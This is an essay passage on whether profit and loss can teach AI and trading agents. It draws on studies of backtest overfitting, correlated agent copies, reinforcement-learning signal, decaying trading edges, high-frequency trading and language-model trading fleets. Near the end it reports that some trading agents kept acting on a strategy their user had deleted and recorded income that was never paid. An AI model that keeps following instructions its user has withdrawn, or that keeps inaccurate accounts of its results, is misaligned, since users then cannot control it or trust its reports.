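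The copy will also tend to perform worse than the past record suggests. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies with no skill and picked the one that did best on half of the data. Its Sharpe ratio was around 1.7 on that half and around 0 on the other. In a second version, where gains tended to reverse, the strategies with the best past records did worst afterwards. According to *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025), the signals with the lowest true Sharpe ratios are the most vulnerable to this kind of overfitting.

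*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have such an edge. The models read news about S&P 500 companies and predicted their share price moves. The researchers chose among models and settings using data from 2025, then fixed their plan and tested it once on sealed data from January to July 2026. The correlation between their own model's predictions and the day's price moves fell from 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 (t-statistic 3.6) to 0.020 in the sealed period (t-statistic 1.7). None of the planned strategies held up after trading costs and a correction for the 545 variants the researchers had logged.

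They then looked for conditions under which the models did better. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight passed a strict rule in two separate quarters, and trading versions of these had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. But each quarter had only 59 trading days, and over so short a period the best of 1,000 independent strategies without skill would average a ratio of about 6.7. In the sealed period, five of the eight signals changed sign and every trading version lost money after costs.

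### Copies that share their luck

Running many copies of an agent may not do much to shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck, because copies of the same language model, reading the same news at the same time, often make the same trades. A hundred copies that traded for a month would together have more than eight years of experience, but if their trades were nearly identical, their results would be little better evidence of skill than one copy's month.

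Suppose that N copies have equally variable returns and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average return is

σ² (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For K independent copies, it would be σ²/K. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of copies:

K = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, K approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The table shows how this affects an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which needs 16 years on its own.

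| Correlation between copies | What 100 copies are worth | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 independent copies | 2 months |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8 years |
| 0.96 | 1.04 | 15 years |

The last row is plausible. Dehkordi and colleagues compared a strategy that used a language model's reading of the news with a simple rule that used only prices. The two shared 92% of their positions, and their daily returns had a 0.96 correlation.

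Correlation also reduces the number of independent attempts in a search. Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The best of 8,800 independent versions should have reached about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is closer to what 100 independent attempts would produce, probably because many of the versions held nearly the same positions. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore corrects for the effective number of independent trials instead of the number of settings tried.

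Correlation does help when an owner wants to know which of two agents is better, because the luck they share cancels out. Suppose one has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other 0.5, with equal volatility. If their returns are independent, telling them apart takes 32 years, but with a correlation of 0.96 it takes about 15 months. Engineers can use this by running the old and new versions of an agent side by side. However, such a large difference between near-identical agents would be rare, since betting on the better one and against the other would have a Sharpe ratio of almost 1.8.

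### One result for thousands of decisions

Even when an owner can tell that an agent is good, the agent still has to work out which of its decisions made it good. This is the credit assignment problem. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, and each adds or subtracts about $1 at random, its monthly profit varies by about $100. Suppose the agent changes one of those decisions in a way that earns an extra $1. It would need about four tries to see the improvement if it could measure that decision separately, but about 40,000 months if it could see only its monthly profits.

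AI researchers have a similar problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and then receives a reward. In supervised training, by contrast, the model predicts each token of a text and is corrected on every one. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the company Thinking Machines, estimates that reinforcement learning provides about 1,000 times less information per token when attempts are thousands of tokens long. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each comes to about two-thirds of a megabyte.

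The gap widens as tasks get longer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that supervised training provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the process. A million-token task that ends in success or failure provides at most one bit in total. The essay cites the programmer Steve Newman's point that training models on month-long work would be slow because they would learn only one bit per month.

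One bit is also the maximum. The essay *bits per sample* gives the information in a pass-or-fail result as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. This equals 1 bit when p is 50% but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. An agent that loses nearly every bid for work, as sami did, therefore learns almost nothing from losing another one.

Reinforcement learning works well despite these figures. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that models often make strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It explains that the few bits in a reward are all about the task, while most of the bits in a text are unrelated to it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. They used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a model with about 7 billion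 parameters, and its score on school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%.

A small amount of information can be enough to improve a capable model. But the maths problems had a reliable reward, because a checker compared each answer with the correct one. Profit is far less reliable. In the betting example, a skilled agent loses 45% of its bets and an unskilled one loses 50%. If an observer starts out undecided between the two, the result of one bet gives only about 0.002 bits of information about which agent placed it. It takes hundreds of bets to get about as much information about skill as one clean pass-or-fail test provides. The essay's explanation for fast learning is convincing for maths and code with good tests, but it doesn't apply to trading profits.

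Agents can partly overcome this by learning from more than their final profit. An error message, a client's complaint or a rejected application can show what went wrong. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that written critiques cut the steps needed for training by more than half. *SRPO* (2026) reports that training takes 10 to 100 times fewer steps with feedback on every token. *bits per sample* notes that an entrepreneur learns very little from whether a company succeeded or failed, and far more from everything that happened along the way. This is probably the best hope for learning in agents that earn money, but most of the information would come from the agent's understanding of events and only a little from its profits.

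### Day traders who keep losing

Many people have tried to learn from their own trading returns. *Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analyzed every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average month, almost 140,000 individuals bought and sold a stock within the same day. As a group, they lost money in each of the 15 years, and their trades lost an average of 0.24% per day after costs.

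Many day traders kept trading despite losses, which suggests they did not learn quickly from their results. Only 44% of those who had day traded on at least ten days were still doing so a year later, and heavy losers were more likely to stop. But among traders with at least 50 days of experience, 95.3% of those with past losses traded again within the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of those with past profits. Traders with a history of losses accounted for nearly three-quarters of all day trading.

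Some of this persistence is understandable because returns are noisy. If a trader's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, which is only a guess, an average loss of 0.24% a day takes about 280 trading days to detect. A trader with 50 days of losses could reasonably blame bad luck. That explanation is much less plausible after 400 days of trading, yet the losers in that group were only slightly more likely than the winners to quit for a year (2.05% against 1.58%). Barber and colleagues suspect that some people are overconfident or enjoy trading, but they couldn't separate the two explanations.

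The records did contain information about skill, since past profits predicted future profits, particularly for experienced traders. An earlier study of the same market, *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014), ranked day traders by one year's returns. The top 500 earned 0.38% a day after fees the next year, while the lowest-ranked traders lost 0.29% a day. But fewer than 1% of all day traders were predictably profitable.

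Skill is easier to detect in a group of 500 than in one person, because much of the individual luck averages out. An exchange or a broker could therefore see a pattern that few traders could see in their own accounts. A program could at least follow a fixed rule for when to stop, without overconfidence or boredom. But its owner might override the rule, and outside income can keep a losing program running, just as a salary keeps a losing day trader going.

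### What speed and simulation can fix

Software may not need years of results, because it can trade thousands of times a day or practise in a simulation. This is often true of high-frequency trading, where ten trading days can be enough to tell skill from luck if the agent has a Sharpe ratio of 10. But the bets have to be mostly independent, because a thousand trades that all depend on one rise in the market are closer to a single bet.

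The edge on each trade also has to exceed the trade's cost. In the sealed test by Dehkordi and colleagues, one strategy traded more than four times its capital each day. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.35 before costs and −6.03 after a charge of 0.1% on each purchase or sale. Because it traded so much, the charges turned a tiny, uncertain gain into a large, steady loss. An owner could detect such a loss in about a month, so profit feedback can remove very bad agents much faster than it can identify slightly better ones.

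Simulation on five years of past prices provides only five years of evidence, however many times an agent replays them, and every new variant it tries is another chance to fit the noise. Language models may also have memorized what happened. Dehkordi and colleagues removed company names, people and dates from the news, then asked models to pick the right company from four candidates. Commercial models succeeded 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing from the amount of news alone. The researchers didn't find that this recognition had driven the models' predictions, but they warn that removing a company's name doesn't make it unidentifiable. The safest remedy they suggest is a further test on news published after the models' release.

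Simulation works much better when each run produces new evidence and someone can check the results. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market met both conditions, since rounds were easy to repeat and each answer was either right or wrong. Software tests can do the same for code. In such cases, though, the test's designer has already decided what counts as good work, which customers' spending was supposed to determine.

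Agents that sell services fall in between. Suppose an agent completes an average of ten jobs a month at $100 each, with monthly costs of $700 and the usual random variation in the number of jobs. Its profits reach a t-statistic of 2 in four or five months, sooner than most trading funds. But if the agent then tries a new prompt that would bring in eleven jobs a month instead of ten, it needs about seven years to confirm the improvement from the number of jobs alone. With 1,000 jobs a month, confirming the same 10% improvement takes less than a month. A developer could therefore confirm it in weeks by pooling results from a hundred small agents with different clients.

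## Trading firms and edges that fade

A long record is useful only if the future resembles the past. Non-stationarity is change over time in the process that generates returns, which makes past results a poor guide to future ones. The third premise requires this change to be slow enough that agents rewarded for their profits this year are still good next year. Trading firms are the best place to test this premise because they have run automated strategies for more than twenty years and see their profits every day.

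An edge can fade because the world changes. In January 2021, small investors on the forum WallStreetBets drove up the shares of GameStop and AMC, which many professionals had bet against. Fortune (2021) reported that an index of hedge funds that rely on AI fell 3.38% that month, its worst month since the index began in 2010. Few of the funds' models are likely to have been trained on anything similar.

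An edge can also fade because rivals copy it. When a second agent buys the shares that the first was about to buy, it pushes the price up and leaves less profit for both. The first agent can lose its income even if its forecasts stay as accurate as before.

Finally, an agent's own trades move prices. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a share will rise by 10 cents, but every 1,000 shares it buys add 1 cent to the average price it pays. It makes the most, $250, by buying 5,000 shares, and makes nothing by buying 10,000. If the owner rewards the $250 profit by doubling the agent's capital, and the agent doubles its trades to match, its profit falls to zero. A simulation on past prices can easily leave this effect out, because recorded prices don't react to simulated orders.

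An agent's knowledge becomes wrong only when the world changes. If other traders copy its strategy, or its own trades move prices against it, the agent is as skilled as before but earns less.

### What happened to 97 published predictors

Trading firms rarely disclose their strategies, so the best data on fading edges come from strategies that academics have published. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or its recent share price gains, that 80 earlier studies had linked to later returns. For most characteristics, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest, then compared its returns in three periods.

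| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 27 years | 0.58% | |
| After those years, before publication | 4.7 years | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 13 years | 0.26% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the averages.

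Luck in the original data can explain the first decline. Researchers try many predictors and publish the ones that worked in their data, so some of the published returns were due to chance. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, because some traders probably read the research before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictors and traded on them.

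Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened the patterns even without publication. But when McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with the others in the same month, which removes any general trend, returns still declined by 53% after publication. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication, and so did bets against stocks that looked overpriced according to the predictors. Returns after publication were also lower where the stocks were cheaper to trade. Copying explains these findings much better than coincidence does. However, McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that the returns had fallen to zero.

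The decline was uneven. Monthly returns held up for a year after the original data ended, then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. In the third and fourth years after publication, they were about 0.4 points below the original level, and they partly recovered in the fifth. These yearly estimates are noisy, but they suggest that copying takes years when the only source is an academic paper.

Returns declined more for predictors whose original returns were higher. Some of those high returns were luck, and the real ones probably attracted more money. This is a problem for economic selection, because an owner who copies whatever has earned the most will tend to choose edges that are about to shrink.

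The average predictor had a t-statistic of 3.55 over 27 years, which implies a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7. At that ratio, the detection time is between eight and nine years. After a decline of 58%, it is almost 50 years. McLean and Pontiff could measure the decline because they pooled 97 portfolios, which someone trading a single strategy cannot do. The portfolios' returns had an average correlation of only 0.033, so together they provided about as much information as 23 independent portfolios.

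### How long an edge has to last

A fading edge may disappear before the firm trading on it can confirm that it exists. Suppose an edge starts with a Sharpe ratio of S, and its expected excess return halves every h years while volatility stays the same. After u years, its Sharpe ratio is S × 2^(−u/h).

The early returns contain the most evidence, so the owner should give them more weight. For a weighted sum of returns, the t-statistic is highest when each period's weight is proportional to its expected return. With those weights, the squared t-statistics of separate periods simply add up. A short period of length du contributes S² × 4^(−u/h) du, and adding the contributions over all future time gives the most evidence that the edge can ever provide:

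t² = S² ∫₀^∞ 4^(−u/h) du = S²h / (2 ln 2)

For t to reach 2, this has to be at least 4, so

S²h ≥ 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5

Below this limit, no record is long enough to detect the edge, because the edge fades faster than evidence for it accumulates. Equivalently, an edge is detectable only if its half-life is at least 1.4 times as long as it would take to detect the edge if it never faded.

| Initial Sharpe ratio | Detection time if the edge never fades | Shortest half-life that allows detection |
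|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 10 | 10 trading days | 14 trading days |

With an initial ratio of 1 and a half-life of four years, the expected t-statistic levels off at 1.7. With a half-life of six years, it reaches 2 only after 11 years, so an owner who waited for that proof before copying the agent would be copying a strategy with just 28% of its edge left. With a half-life of ten years, the wait is just under six years and two-thirds of the edge remains.

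If the initial ratio is 3 and the edge has a half-life of one year, the owner can expect a t-statistic of 2 after about eight months, when 62% of the edge is left. If the half-life is six months instead, the expected t-statistic never exceeds 1.8.

These figures are optimistic. They give only an even chance of passing the test, and an 80% chance requires S²h of about 11. They also depend on the ideal weights, which the owner can use only by knowing the half-life in advance. An owner who weights all returns equally needs S²h of at least 6.8 and has to stop at the right time, because the t-statistic peaks after 1.8 half-lives and then falls as weak recent returns dilute the strong early ones.

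The published predictors show how an ordinary edge compares with the limit. The middle of the period after publication came about 11 years after the original data ended. A decline of 58% over 11 years corresponds to a half-life of about nine years, if the decline is treated as steady. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, S²h is a little over 4. A trader who started using the average predictor when the original data ended therefore could not expect to confirm it from the profits, however long they traded. Academics found it only because they had 27 earlier years of prices to study.

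### Learning when rewards drift

A learning agent might do better than an owner who waits for a t-statistic of 2, because it can shift gradually towards whatever seems to be working, but this too has a limit. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, studied a gambler who picks one of K slot machines in each of T rounds and sees only that machine's payout. The machines' average payouts, which lie between 0 and 1, can change at any time. They measured this drift by finding the largest change in any machine's average between each round and the next, then adding these changes up to get a total, V.

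The gambler's regret is the gap between the expected winnings and those of someone who always knows which machine is currently best. Besbes and colleagues proved that the lowest regret any method can guarantee is of the order of

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

If payouts never change, good methods keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T. With two machines and a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 payouts, compared with roughly 10,000 when payouts drift by a total of 1, ignoring constant factors.

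The proof uses the same conflict between the time it takes to detect an edge and how soon the edge fades. It divides the rounds into stretches, and in each stretch one randomly chosen machine pays slightly more than the rest. The difference is so small that the gambler would need about the whole stretch to identify the better machine. By then a different machine pays more, so what the gambler has learned is useless.

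Using more old data reduces the effect of luck, but some of that data describes machines that have since changed. Besbes and colleagues' method discards all its data at fixed intervals and starts again, and its regret is within a small factor of the best possible. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that an agent can achieve regret of the same order by using only the most recent results or by gradually reducing the weight of old ones. It also adapts these methods to payouts with extreme values, which are common in trading.

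The average loss per round depends on the cube root of the rate of drift, so the drift has to be eight times slower to halve the loss. If a market changes as much each year as it did the year before, the average loss never shrinks to zero. More experience then helps an agent keep up with the market but doesn't bring it closer to the best available strategy. In simulations by Besbes and colleagues, regret grew almost exactly in proportion to time when the total drift grew nearly in proportion to time.

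This bound describes the worst case, and real markets may change in more predictable ways. A trader can also estimate what an unused strategy would have earned, whereas the gambler learns nothing about unplayed machines. That makes experiments cheaper, but it doesn't make old prices more relevant. Knowing the rate of drift in advance also helps, but traders don't know it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) describes the general case of unknown drift and little noise as still open.

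Both limits apply to a single edge or a fixed set of strategies, but an agent that keeps finding new edges can escape them. If it replaces each edge as it fades, its overall Sharpe ratio could stay at 1 for decades even though no edge lasts more than a few months. At that ratio, its owner could tell skill from luck in about four years. Profit feedback would then reward the ability to find edges, which is much closer to a general capability than any one strategy. The claim depends on whether that ability belongs to the program or to its human developers.

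### Speed in high-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms, which use fast computers to make many small trades, should be the easiest case for profit feedback. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) uses regulators' records of every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014 and identifies 16 such firms. The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, but at the 90th percentile the ratio was 11. An edge that strong takes eight trading days to detect and needs a half-life of only 11 trading days, so fading edges are hardly a problem for the best of these firms.

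Baron and colleagues measured how quickly each firm could react when someone accepted one of its standing offers. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds (millionths of a second) in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Firms outside the five fastest made around $1,400 a day in trading revenue from these stocks, and the fastest made almost five times as much. Revenue depended on how a firm's speed ranked against the others'. Once the researchers took that rank into account, reaction time in microseconds no longer had a clear effect on revenue.

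The fastest firms also earned no more per krona traded than slower ones. They seem to have been no better at interpreting news, but they reached more opportunities first.

There is some evidence that speed caused the higher revenue. The Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to its computers in 2011 and 2012. Firms that moved up in the speed ranking around these upgrades improved their results compared with firms that moved down, although this comparison covers only seven cases. One way the firms became faster was to buy a better connection, which did not require their trading programs to discover anything.

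Economic selection also removed weak entrants. New firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. But the top firms' share of revenue did not fall over the five years.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. When the price of one asset changes, offers to trade related assets are briefly out of date. Fast firms try to accept these offers before the traders who posted them can cancel. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts, so the researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

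The average FTSE 100 stock had 537 races a day. The winner usually beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds and gained about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after a losing one because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. A firm in hundreds of races a day can average out that luck within hours.

Profit therefore gives these firms quick and reliable feedback, but that feedback mostly reflects their speed relative to their rivals. The firms respond by redesigning their systems, and the trading programs contribute little to that work. Aquilina and colleagues list investments in microwave links, undersea cables, trading rules built into hardware, and even equipment on the roofs of exchanges, but consider highly skilled people perhaps the most important investment of all.

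### What trading firms spend on improvement

Many trading firms now use large machine-learning models and compete more on prediction than on speed. They are spending heavily on researchers and computers. If the models improved mainly by learning from their own profits, the firms would need little besides capital and time.

Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment*, an October 2026 summary of a Bloomberg report, reports first-year pay of $450,000 to $650,000 for people with doctorates in machine learning, and up to $800,000 for some. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Capital Fund Management, which manages about $35 billion, has set up a laboratory where researchers can work on long-term questions without immediate pressure to produce trading signals. The firm is shielding some of its research from profit feedback,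 presumably because short-term profits poorly predict which ideas will matter.

The spending on computers is even larger. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* reports that XTX Markets has more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, up from 20,000 in 2024. It also puts the reported value of two cloud computing contracts signed by Jane Street at $19 billion. Hudson River Trading is spending $1 billion on AI, including a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, according to Butcher's *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds* (2026). Many of these figures come from the firms' own websites or press reports of private deals, so they are uncertain, but spending is clearly rising.

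Trading firms' models learn mostly from huge archives of prices, orders and other data that would exist even if the firm had never traded. A firm's own profits are a tiny part of what its models learn from.

Some hedge funds come closer to economic selection by dividing themselves into "pods", teams that usually pay for the resources they use. An anonymous infrastructure engineer told Butcher that this model is becoming "stressed", because it is hard to charge individual pods for a data centre that will pay off only in the future. A team judged on this year's profit has little reason to pay for something that will help every team in five years. A central budget solves the problem by weakening the link between each team's profits and its resources.

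The firms also get much of their new capability from outside the trading industry. The chips and many of the methods come from the AI industry. Researchers have moved from Google DeepMind to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, though Hudson River Trading has also lost employees to OpenAI. Better trading systems in 2026 are therefore partly a result of general AI progress, which trading profits help finance but do not direct.

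### Funds built on evolved strategies

A few companies have tried to use evolution to automate the search for edges. The best documented is Sentient Technologies, a San Francisco start-up that had raised $143 million by the time Fanatical Futurist's *No humans required* (2017) described its trading system. Its founders spent almost a decade on the system before they started a hedge fund in late 2016.

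Bloomberg's *AI Hedge Fund Is Said to Liquidate After Less Than Two Years* (2018) describes how the fund's system worked. Thousands of computers created what amounted to trillions of virtual traders, which the company called "genes". Each gene traded imaginary money in simulations built from historical data. The system discarded the genes that lost money and spliced together parts of the profitable ones. It could simulate 1,800 trading days in a few minutes. This is economic selection with variation and inheritance, run faster and on a larger scale than any real market would allow.

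The fund, which managed less than $100 million, gained 4% in 2017. It had made nothing in 2018 by the time of the report, and it told investors that it would liquidate.

Like any search through old prices, the design could pick traders that had only been lucky. If the system used only 1,800 trading days of history, or about seven years, the best of a trillion independent traders without skill would have shown a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7. Spliced genes share many parts, so there were far fewer independent attempts, but the winners' simulated profits would still have been a poor guide to their skill.

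However, the fund's failure is weak evidence about evolution itself. It would take about four years of returns to prove that a fund has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and Sentient's traded for less than two. Its competitors also struggled in 2018, when an index of 15 AI hedge funds was nearly flat after gaining an average of 10.5% a year until then. Sentient's returns aren't enough to tell whether its fund had a small real edge or none.

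There is even less to learn from Aidyia, a Hong Kong company whose fund began trading American shares in January 2016. Its chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, said of the system that "if we all die, it would keep trading." According to *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund* (l33tdawg, 2016), an excerpt from press coverage of the launch, the system chose and made its trades without human help, using several kinds of AI, including one inspired by genetic evolution. But people had built it and would continue to modify it as needed, so even this system traded more autonomously than it improved.

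Goertzel reported a 2% return on the first day, on an undisclosed amount of money. The fund's later returns don't seem to be public. One day's return is almost no evidence of how good a fund is, since even a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 3 has an expected daily gain of about a fifth of its daily standard deviation.

Neither fund shows that evolved strategies can't work. *Methods Matter* (2020) points out that someone who improves an automated trading system does best to keep it secret and hope that no competitor finds it too. This secrecy makes successes less visible than failures. It also slows improvement across the industry, because each firm has to rediscover what others already know. The same paper casts doubt on the accepted ranking of four well-known trading algorithms, so even published strategies may not be as good as their reputations suggest.

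### When everyone improves at once

The evidence so far still allows a strong argument for profit feedback. Profit measures an advantage over rivals, so it can stay flat while every agent improves quickly. If all the firms in the Swedish market had become six times faster overnight, their ranking would have stayed the same and their revenues would have stayed roughly the same. Fading edges fit this argument well, because an edge that disappears when rivals copy it is a sign that the rivals have learned something.

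Hudson River Trading's financial results don't show how much its models have improved. Its revenue and net income in the third quarter of 2026 were the same as a year earlier, while its spending on computing rose. The new computers may have achieved nothing, or they may have been just enough to keep up with rivals who were also buying computers. One quarter is also a short period, and the firm's trading revenue for the year had already passed $21 billion, more than in any previous full year.

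Speed is the clearest measure of absolute improvement because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. The fastest firm in the Swedish market cut its reaction time by more than 80% in four years. The five fastest firms as a group improved even more, from over 1,280 microseconds to nearly the leader's reaction time. Aquilina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that traders had measured speed in milliseconds a decade earlier and now measured it in microseconds or even nanoseconds. Firms competing for profit therefore improved rapidly in absolute terms, which revenue figures alone would not have shown.

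The improvement was narrow, though. Reacting in 10 microseconds doesn't make a program better at anything else. The average reaction time across all 16 firms also stayed at around 25 milliseconds for the whole five years, evidently because many of them were competing on something other than speed.

Trading costs are a broader measure, because they reflect whether the improvement helps anyone outside the firms. The move from human traders to computers clearly reduced these costs, but studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite suggest that most of the reduction came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The race from milliseconds to nanoseconds came mostly afterwards, when costs were falling much less. The races may even keep costs up, because anyone who offers to trade at a fixed price has to charge a little extra to cover losses to faster firms. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending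 the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They put the amount at stake at about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, though that figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange.

So firms kept improving what profit rewarded long after the improvements had stopped being of much use to their customers. A forecast that relies on markets to produce generally capable agents depends on profit continuing to reward improvements that are useful to customers.

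The accuracy of prices is a third measure, and the one that most favours the reply. The decline that McLean and Pontiff found means that stock prices came to reflect public information better, because investors as a group had become more skilled at using it. But they acquired that skill partly by reading the work of academics, who had studied decades of old prices and did not need to trade at a profit. Profit's role was to give investors a reason to read the papers and to remove some who didn't.

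A more direct test would be to run a firm's 2020 trading system alongside its current one in today's market. The difference in their results would show how much the firm has improved, even if its profits had been flat throughout. Luck that affected both systems would largely cancel out, so the test might take only months. Trading firms are well placed to run this comparison, and some probably do, but they have good reason not to publish the results.

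## Language-model agents that trade and run businesses

DX Research Group is a laboratory that builds trading agents on language models. Unlike most trading firms, it has published a six-month record that includes its losses and the findings it had to retract. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to describe two fleets totalling about 4,000 agents. These agents traded at live prices and could see results within hours, so they had far more chance to improve through profit and loss than the OpenLife agents did.

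### Two fleets of trading agents

In both fleets, a user created an agent by choosing five settings, such as how often it should trade and how much risk it should take, and describing a strategy in plain words. A language model then made the trades.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2026) | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 funded vaults | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
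| Money | Users' own cryptocurrency | Mostly paper accounts starting at $10,000 |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Language model | Qwen3-235B for every agent | qwen3.7-plus for most agents |

A vault is an account that one user funds and one agent trades. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly because other people are talking about them. Perpetual futures are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire.

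16.2% of the vaults finished in profit, and the median vault gave back 49% of its user's money. Together, users withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so either the worst vaults were small or a minority made large gains. Fees could explain much of the median loss. At 2.3% a trade, a vault that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices had never moved.

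The vaults also tended to make the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour, and portfolios became more alike as the tournament went on. The 21 days therefore provided much less evidence about which agents were good than you would expect from the number of accounts.

Over four days in August, the DXAP agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched sample of retail traders on the same exchange. This gap is only about 1.4 standard errors after correcting for the fact that trades on the same day depend on the same price moves. Treating the agents' 353 trades as independent would put the gap at more than three standard errors, but Barton and colleagues estimate that doing so makes their margins of error about 2.5 times too small.

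The losses are much less doubtful. By 26 July the agents had lost $217,000 at a common fee rate, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. The paper accounts also left out some costs of real trading, such as the worse prices that large orders get.

### Last month's winners

Barton and colleagues also checked whether agents that did well in one period did well in the next. The rank correlation between two periods was 0.018, where 1 means the agents finished in the same order and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. If they used the standard test, the p-value of 0.93 implies that they compared only about 25 agents. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. A second test, apparently on much more data, found a correlation of 0.07, which was not statistically significant but does not rule out a weak relation.

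A weak relation is all one could expect over such short periods, even if some agents were much better than others. Suppose the agents' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of s. Luck adds a standard deviation of about 1/√T to ratios measured over T years, so the expected correlation between two periods of that length is

s² / (s² + 1/T)

If s = 1, roughly the gap between a good hedge fund and an outstanding one, and each period lasts five weeks, the correlation is 0.09. An owner who copied an agent with an above-average record could expect only 9% of its lead to last. The DXAP results therefore don't show whether the agents were equally skilled or the periods were too short to reveal differences in skill. Either way, moving money to last month's winners would have achieved very little.

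Other comparisons show that much of the record was noise. Identical copies of one prompt template ended about $3,500 apart. When the researchers shifted an agent's schedule by 15 minutes, one version lost $88 and the other gained $21. An owner testing two different prompts would probably have attributed gaps like these to the prompts.

The researchers made this mistake themselves and retracted three findings. In two of them, they had identified a group of agents as the only profitable one. One p-value that they kept recalculating as data arrived went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. In their final analysis, none of the 23 groups (defined by trading style, prompt template or starting date) was reliably profitable.

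### What the agents wrote down

DXAP agents could keep notes from one turn to the next, which gave them a way to learn from returns without any change to the language model. But the more often an agent wrote notes, the less money it tended to make (correlation −0.20, p = 0.002). The notes may not have caused the losses, because an agent that is losing money has more to write about.

Some of the notes were clearly harmful, though, because an agent that relies on them can repeat an old mistake in later trades. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Other agents recorded income that the simulated exchange never paid. Two-thirds of all memory operations were attempts to condense the notes, and 40% of those attempts made the file longer.

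### What the developers changed

Barton and colleagues learned much more from the logs than the agents learned from their own notes. The median agent position used fivefold leverage in both calm and turbulent markets. Almost half of the positions that were up at least 3% at some point in their first day closed at a loss.

The most useful remedy was an exit rule that closed a position once it had lost 2% or gained 4%. In a paired comparison, this rule improved the average result by 0.39% per position. About 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations, in which the exchange closes a losing position because the money behind it has nearly run out. However, even the best of the 16 exit rules the researchers tested lost an average of about 0.1% per position, which is too close to zero to distinguish from breaking even.

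Warning the agents about liquidation did not work. When prompted to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, agents often did so but still traded the same amount. Agents that stated this distance were liquidated in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for those that did not.

The exit rule is an example of redesign. Losses prompted the developers to look for a problem, but they found the remedy by studying the price paths of 6,400 positions and would have learned very little from final balances alone.

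The group has also started to train its own model by fine-tuning a language model on 41,203 logged turns. This improved the model's score on an internal test of trading decisions from 119 to 96 (lower is better). The result is early, and the group does not claim that the model earns more. The model learned from the logged examples and received no reward for profit.

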